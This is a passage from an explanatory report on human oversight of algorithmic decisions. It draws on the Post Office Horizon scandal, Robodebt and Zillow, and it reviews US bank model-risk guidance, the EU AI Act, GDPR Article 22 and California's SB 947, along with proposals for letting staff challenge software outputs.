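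Subpostmasters, who were mostly self-employed, ran the branches. The Post Office generally required them to cover shortfalls with their own money. Over 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office itself prosecuted most of them.

Operators reported problems from the beginning. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, called the helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000, which doubled as she followed the helpline's instructions. Lee Castleton, in Bridlington, called 91 times. Many operators later said that the helpline told them nobody else was having this trouble.

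An operator could see only one branch, so this was hard to disprove, but the Post Office and Fujitsu could see calls from all over the country. One operator who reports an unexplained shortfall may look careless or dishonest, but 100 such reports are a reason to examine the software.

Horizon also made it hard to record a disagreement. After a change in 2005, operators could not mark a shortfall as disputed on the system. They had to accept the figure before they could start the next accounting period, then take up the dispute by phone. Some declared that the cash was there when it wasn't, partly because they feared losing their branch and partly because of how the software was designed. The Post Office then prosecuted them for false accounting, using those declarations as evidence.

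### What the Post Office and Fujitsu knew

Fujitsu's engineers knew about some of the faults. In February 2006 an engineer wrote that one fault had been around for years and affected a number of branches most weeks. The Post Office was then suing Castleton for about £25,000. It won in January 2007, and the court ordered him to pay legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

In August 2010 a Post Office manager, Rod Ismay, wrote a paper setting out reasons to trust Horizon. He argued against an independent review, partly because the Post Office would have to disclose it in court and might have to halt its prosecutions. The Royal Commission gave a similar reason for Campbell's decision to stop the legal advice on Robodebt. In both cases, the serious consequences a warning could have were a reason not to seek one.

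That autumn, staff from both companies discussed a fault that had affected about 60 branches. In their notes, they raised concerns that operators would lose confidence in Horizon if they learned of the fault, and that the fault could affect court cases. Within weeks, a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, of stealing £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sent her to prison. The Post Office had not told her lawyers about the fault.

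In July 2013 the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in its prosecutions had not told the courts about faults he knew of. Lawyers for people appealing against their convictions did not see this advice until 2020.

In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled on a claim by 555 Post Office branch operators. He found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts without the operator's knowledge. The Post Office had long denied this.

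Operators had warned of the problem many times. Helpline staff treated their calls as separate problems, and senior people who later saw evidence of a wider fault continued to defend the system. In the first volume of his report, published in July 2025, the public inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that some senior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could produce errors, yet the company maintained that its data was always accurate. He also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

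### The presumption that computers work

English law made the operators' warnings easier to reject. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament removed this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it was impractical. After that, courts presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

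A defendant who produced such evidence could still make the prosecution prove that the computer was reliable. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of faults, so operators who said the figures were wrong could seldom show why. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and said that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof by treating every shortfall as a real loss that the accused had to explain. Robodebt put much the same burden on people who could not find their old payslips.

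The fact that most computers work properly most of the time is weak support for the presumption, because prosecutors don't choose cases at random. Suppose there are 10,000 branches. In one year, theft causes a large shortfall in ten of them, and software faults make Horizon show a large shortfall that doesn't exist in another ten. Horizon's figures are right for 9,990 branches, or 99.9%. But if the Post Office investigates only the 20 branches with large shortfalls, Horizon is wrong in half of those cases.

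An Act of Parliament quashed hundreds of the remaining convictions in May 2024. By mid-2025 the government and the Post Office had paid more than £1 billion in compensation to over 7,000 people. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

Reversing the presumption that computers work correctly might cause new problems, since prosecutors would have to prove that every phone and breathalyser was working even when nobody had reason to doubt it. A narrower rule could require them to disclose a system's known faults and any similar complaints. This would have given Misra's lawyers the notes from the 2010 meeting and given Castleton's lawyers the engineer's email.

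## What staff need in order to challenge an algorithm

Disclosure rules help people only once a case reaches court. Staff who work with software need to be able to challenge it before it harms anyone. Bank regulators in the United States have tried to describe what staff need in order to do this.

### Effective challenge

In 2011 the Federal Reserve sent banks a letter, SR 11-7, asking for "effective challenge" of their models. This meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who could identify a model's limitations and get it changed. The FDIC adopted the same guidance in 2017. Under this guidance, critics need competence, meaning enough technical knowledge to analyse the model. They also need an incentive, which is stronger when they are separate from the people who built the model and when pay and company culture reward criticism. Finally, they need influence, which comes from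 formal authority, standing in the organisation and the support of senior managers.

People who use a model can challenge it too, but the 2011 guidance warned banks not to rely on them alone. Users concentrate on what affects their own results or pay, and seldom question an output that benefits them. They may also think a model is safe because its results look good for the organisation. Robodebt's managers were falsely reassured in this way, because every false debt counted as a saving. The guidance therefore told banks to seek criticism from outside the business line that uses the model.

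The former Zillow analyst was competent to question a valuation in his own market, though perhaps not a forecast of prices three months ahead. He had an incentive to object to additions that were too high, because they worsened his accuracy figures, but he had almost no influence. The people trying to reach the purchase target probably had more influence, but less incentive to object, because the additions helped them reach it.

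In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. Effective challenge now requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". The definition lists independence instead of incentive, although the new guidance mentions misaligned incentives elsewhere. The change matters because a reviewer can be independent of the sales team and still gain nothing by finding a fault.

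The new guidance is also narrower. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. It also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed-rule software that isn't based on statistical, economic or financial theory.

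Zillow was not a bank, but a bank that added the same 7% mark-up in a spreadsheet could argue that this step falls under the exclusion for simple arithmetic, even if the underlying valuation comes from a model. Robodebt's averaging was also arithmetic. Staff need a way to challenge the whole calculation that produces a decision, because the fault may lie in a step too simple to count as a model.

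### Which rules let a reviewer say no

Binding laws differ in how much power they give the person who checks an output. Some require a review but don't specify what happens if the reviewer disagrees.

| Rule | Decisions it covers | Applies from | What a reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on automated valuation models | Valuations of homes as security for mortgages | October 1, 2025 | Test random samples, with no stated power to block a valuation |
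| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | Override an output or stop the system, if the employer grants real authority |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions about a person made solely by automated processing | May 25, 2018 | Intervene when the affected person asks, with no stated powers |
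| California's SB 947 | Disciplining and dismissing employees | July 1, 2027 | Stop the employer from using an output the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading |

The US valuation rule would not have covered Zillow Offers, which valued houses in order to buy them itself. According to the Federal Register, the rule applies to mortgage lenders, and to companies that package mortgages into securities, when they use software to value a borrower's main home as collateral. Some commenters on the draft wanted it to cover automated valuations of main homes for any purpose. The agencies kept the narrower scope, which they said fitted the statute and would cost less to comply with. If an iBuyer also ran a mortgage business, the rule would cover an automated valuation it used when lending to someone buying one of its houses.

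Lenders must have controls designed to ensure a high level of confidence in the software's valuations, protect against data manipulation, seek to avoid conflicts of interest, provide for random sample testing and reviews, and comply with discrimination law. They can decide how to organise these controls. Random samples are useful because they include valuations that nobody has complained about. But a lender could employ someone to test a sample every month without letting that person stop the software.

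The EU's AI Act comes closer to giving reviewers power. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, those who develop high-risk systems must allow the people overseeing a system to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, or to stop the system safely. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), under the article these people should also understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of their own automation bias.

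The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support those people. This list resembles the banks' three conditions, except that it leaves out incentive. An organisation must also suspend the system and alert the authorities if it has reason to think that using it as instructed presents a serious risk.

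That omission could matter in a case like naviHealth's. A locked field that stopped staff from changing an output would probably break Article 14. A target for following the output is harder to judge. The software would let a case manager approve more days, and her job description might authorise it, but doing so could still damage her record. Article 26 leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures, and an employer could argue that this includes setting targets. A regulator could reply that staff who are penalised for justified overrides don't have real authority to make them.

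The AI Act's strictest requirement for human review applies to software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If either reviewer is unsure, the match can't be acted on, whereas in most of the cases in this report, silence or delay left the software's output in place. There is a large exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law can waive the two-person check.

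None of these oversight duties is in force yet. *Article 113*, as amended in 2026, sets the dates in the table for Articles 14 and 26. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

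The Act would also not have covered several of the worst failures. Its list of high-risk uses does not include pricing houses, and its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging and Horizon's bookkeeping would therefore probably fall outside it. Organisations covered by the Act must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. That might be too short for an iBuyer, which still owns about a quarter of its houses after six months and would need the logs to see which prices had been wrong.

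The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, protects the person affected by a decision. Article 22 generally forbids decisions made solely by automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

A company might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to use a related tactic, in which one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. A woman could not get a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA said it only provided information and its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score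 was itself an automated decision if it played "a determining role" in whether the bank would lend. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost every case when the score was poor.

The Court of Justice was concerned that if only the bank were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA's score would go unexplained. SCHUFA would not have to explain it, and the bank could not, because SCHUFA had kept its method to itself. The Court considered what usually happens in practice, not just who formally makes the decision. European law does not apply to the UnitedHealth case, but the same reasoning would make it harder to argue that only doctors deny care. Applying it would require checking how often the doctors' decisions differed from what the software and its targets implied.

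However, the court did not say how often a bank must follow a score before the score becomes the decision. A bank that follows the score 97% of the time might have an excellent score, or it might have loan officers who are afraid to disagree with it. The bank might even tell them to reject a few recommendations so that they appear to be making the decisions. The ruling also gives the borrower rights but gives nothing to a loan officer who thinks the score is wrong.

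California's SB 947 gives reviewers the clearest power to reject an algorithm's output. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars an employer from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, it must have a person check the decision against supporting evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision.

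The law covers only discipline and dismissal, so it would not help an analyst who doubts a house price or a nurse who doubts an alert. The employer can also still dismiss the person on other evidence. A California Legislature analysis shows that an earlier draft required an independent investigation whenever an output assisted such a decision. The final law requires corroboration only when the employer relies primarily on the output, so employers have a reason to describe it as one factor among several. But once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small for a large company, but courts can also award damages and order the employer to stop the violations.

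SB 947 forbids retaliation against employees who complain or help to enforce it. It does not mention reviewers separately, so a court may have to decide whether an employer can demote a manager for rejecting too many of an algorithm's outputs. The law might also protect some staff who override software in other work. Suppose a Californian company dismissed a case manager mainly because her patients stayed longer than an algorithm had forecast. She could argue that the company had relied primarily on the algorithm to dismiss her. A reviewer who found the forecasts too short could then prevent the company from using them against her. No court has considered this argument, and the company might reply that it relied on her performance and used the forecast only to measure it.

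### Can human oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, who co-ran the 2019 experiment with pretrial risk scores, thinks requiring human oversight can protect bad software. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies rely on. They defer to wrong outputs and override good ones, and explanations or training do not reliably help.

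If Green is right, a human reviewer does little to reduce errors but makes the system easier to defend. A government can buy a questionable algorithm, add an official who approves its results, and tell critics that a person makes every decision. The vendor can blame the official for mistakes, and the official can blame the software. Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight would work. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

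Robodebt supports much of this argument. Colleen Taylor could not have made the scheme lawful by taking more care on individual cases, but a proper review beforehand could have stopped it. A Cabinet committee did review the proposal, but without seeing the legal advice. Green's remedy works only if the reviewers see the unfavourable evidence, and junior staff may be the ones who have it.

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught many of their software's wrong scores, and this is the best evidence against Green's position. A review before launch cannot find a database fault that appears later, in daily use. Green's general claim about people's limits depends partly on averages, and these workers had information that participants in many experiments lack.

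The two positions are largely compatible. An agency should have to justify its software before using it, and staff should still be able to object afterwards. Green's point is strongest against a rule that only requires an organisation to have a reviewer. To answer it, the organisation would have to show that the reviewer catches errors, for example by testing them on old cases with known mistakes. If a reviewer misses 18 of 20 mistakes, the organisation should stop citing that person as a safeguard.

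Reviewers can also be blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can absorb blame in a way that protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

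In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room led the operators to believe the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators then made the accident worse by cutting back the emergency cooling. It was easy to blame them for that, although the design of the control room had hidden information they needed.

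The analyst at Zillow had to explain why houses had failed to sell at prices he could not change. The Post Office's branch operators were in a much worse position, since they had to repay shortfalls in accounts that Fujitsu's staff could alter without telling them. The judge who fears extra blame for overriding a recommendation could avoid it by following the software, but the analyst and the branch operators had no way to avoid blame.

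A law that assigns oversight to a named person can make that person's position worse if the employer withholds the time or authority to do the job. For example, a hospital might make a nurse responsible for overseeing sepsis alerts but require a doctor's permission to ignore one. If the doctor does not answer and the treatment prompted by the alert harms the patient, the record will show that the nurse was in charge. The hospital could reduce this risk by recording who had the power to change each part of the decision. But limited control does not excuse everything. A Fujitsu engineer who knew of faults in Horizon could have told the courts about them, even though he could not repair the system alone.

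### Show each part of the price separately

A company can start by making clear who chose which number. At Zillow, a single addition could stand for expected price growth, market share or both. For the house next to the derelict one, the company could have displayed the price like this, leaving out repairs and fees:

| Part of the price | Amount | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Model's valuation | $400,000 | Modelling team |
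| Analyst's correction | −$20,000 | Analyst |
| Expected growth before resale (2%) | +$7,600 | Forecasting team |
| Addition to win more houses (5.5%) | +$20,900 | Head of pricing |
| Total | $408,500 | |

Suppose the company later sells the house for $386,000, a loss of $22,500. The analyst's valuation plus expected growth comes to $387,600, so the forecast was only $1,600 too high. The head of pricing chose to pay the other $20,900 for market share. The analyst no longer has to explain that part of the loss, and the head of pricing can't attribute it to the model.

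With this display, the analyst can also see which number to dispute and who is responsible for it. If the analyst thinks that market share isn't worth $20,900 a house, the head of pricing can reasonably disagree.

This arrangement takes little extra work, because the software already has to calculate each part. Managers may still resist it because it leaves a written record of a decision to overpay. That record could help shareholders who sue, but it could also help the company if the addition was an honest forecast.

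### Limits that stop purchases

An automatic limit does not depend on whether an analyst speaks up or a manager listens. The FDIC text includes limits on a model's use among the ways to control the risk that remains after testing. For a house buyer, a natural limit is the number of unsold houses it has bought with a mark-up. If it can afford to lose *L*, the average house costs *P*, and the mark-up *m* might turn out to be a pure loss, the most it should hold is

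L / (mP)

A $20 million loss limit would allow Zillow to hold about 714 houses at $400,000 each with a 7% mark-up. At the rate it was buying in its peak quarter, Zillow would have reached that number in about a week. It would then have had to wait for houses to sell, lower the mark-up, or ask someone senior to raise the limit. Whoever raised it would have had to accept a larger possible loss in their own name.

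A limit like this would sometimes block profitable purchases. If prices kept rising, the company would lose those purchases to Opendoor, and its contractors might leave during the pause. The company should therefore set the limit before buying starts, when nobody is yet trying to meet a purchase target. Someone without such a target should decide when to lift it.

Wikipedia offers some evidence of what happens when software is stopped. Its volunteers run automated programs, called bots, that remove vandalism, and administrators can block a bot that causes problems without waiting for its owner to agree. In *When the Levee Breaks* (2013), Geiger and Halfaker studied four periods in 2011 when a major anti-vandalism bot, ClueBot NG, went offline. Bad edits took nearly twice as long to undo, but people and other tools eventually undid them. The site could still correct itself because volunteers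 still knew how to do the work.

A bot is easier to stop than many other systems because a bad edit takes one click to reverse. A hospital that turned off its sepsis alerts could not undo a missed infection a week later. But the finding suggests that it is useful to keep enough people in practice that an organisation can manage with the software switched off. UC Davis could do without the BioButton partly because it had kept its existing monitors running.

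### Reviewers, reports and deadlines

A reviewer who can refuse purchases should not have to meet the purchase target. However, a reviewer whom managers blame for bad purchases but never for missed good ones will learn to refuse too much. Most owners who do not sell to the company sell to somebody else, so the company can check later whether a refusal was right and judge the reviewer on both kinds of mistake.

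Independent reviewers still depend on information from staff, who may keep quiet because they fear punishment or expect nothing to change. Legal protection against punishment has gaps. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. An analyst who says a price is too high is usually reporting a mistake rather than fraud, so the company needs its own rule to protect staff who report mistakes.

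A deadline for replies addresses staff's fear that reporting is pointless. The Federal Reserve notes that good documentation can help a bank track responses as well as recommendations. The company could record each objection and the reason for it, name the person who must answer, and require a reply to the evidence within five working days. If no reply came, it would suspend the disputed addition in that market. At its peak, Zillow bought about 30 houses a week in each market. If each cost $28,000 too much, a one-week deadline would limit the loss in one market to about $840,000 before a reply was due. The former analyst recalls that the additions lasted about eight months.

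If an objection automatically suspended the addition, staff could obstruct a decision they merely disliked. The company could require a checkable fact, or similar objections from at least two analysts, before the deadline applied. It would also need people to answer the objections. If 250 analysts each filed one objection a week and each answer took half an hour, the answers would take 125 hours a week, or about three full-time jobs. Answering objections with the same cause as a group would reduce the work and make a general fault easier to see.

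### What it costs in speed and consistency

Sending every disagreement to a second reviewer would slow most companies down, but they could send only the large ones. In the earlier example, where the model's typical error is 4% and the analyst's is 5%, the two prices differ by more than 10% on about 12% of houses when nothing is wrong. If only those houses were reviewed, the other 88% could go ahead at once. If the market then fell by 5% and only the analysts noticed, the share needing review would nearly double to about 23%, and that increase would be a warning. A manager who saw only the delay might respond by raising the 10% threshold, so managers should have to find out why the queue has grown before they raise it.

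Human judgment also makes prices less consistent. Two owners with identical houses get the same offer from the model, but may get different offers if different analysts review the houses. If each analyst's price replaces the model's, the two offers typically differ by √2 × 5%, or about $28,000 on a $400,000 house. If the company instead gives the analyst's price a weight of 0.39, as in the best combination of the analyst's and model's prices, the difference falls to about $11,000.

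An iBuyer may accept that variation in exchange for more accurate prices on average. A benefits agency has a stronger reason to treat identical cases alike, because people have a legal right to the correct payment. It could keep a uniform rule for calculating debts but let any officer pause a debt when the file contains evidence against it. A second officer would then decide the case by a fixed date. The agency would collect some valid debts a few weeks late, but someone like the woman who stopped work in December would not have to pay A$6,435 before anyone looked at her payslips.
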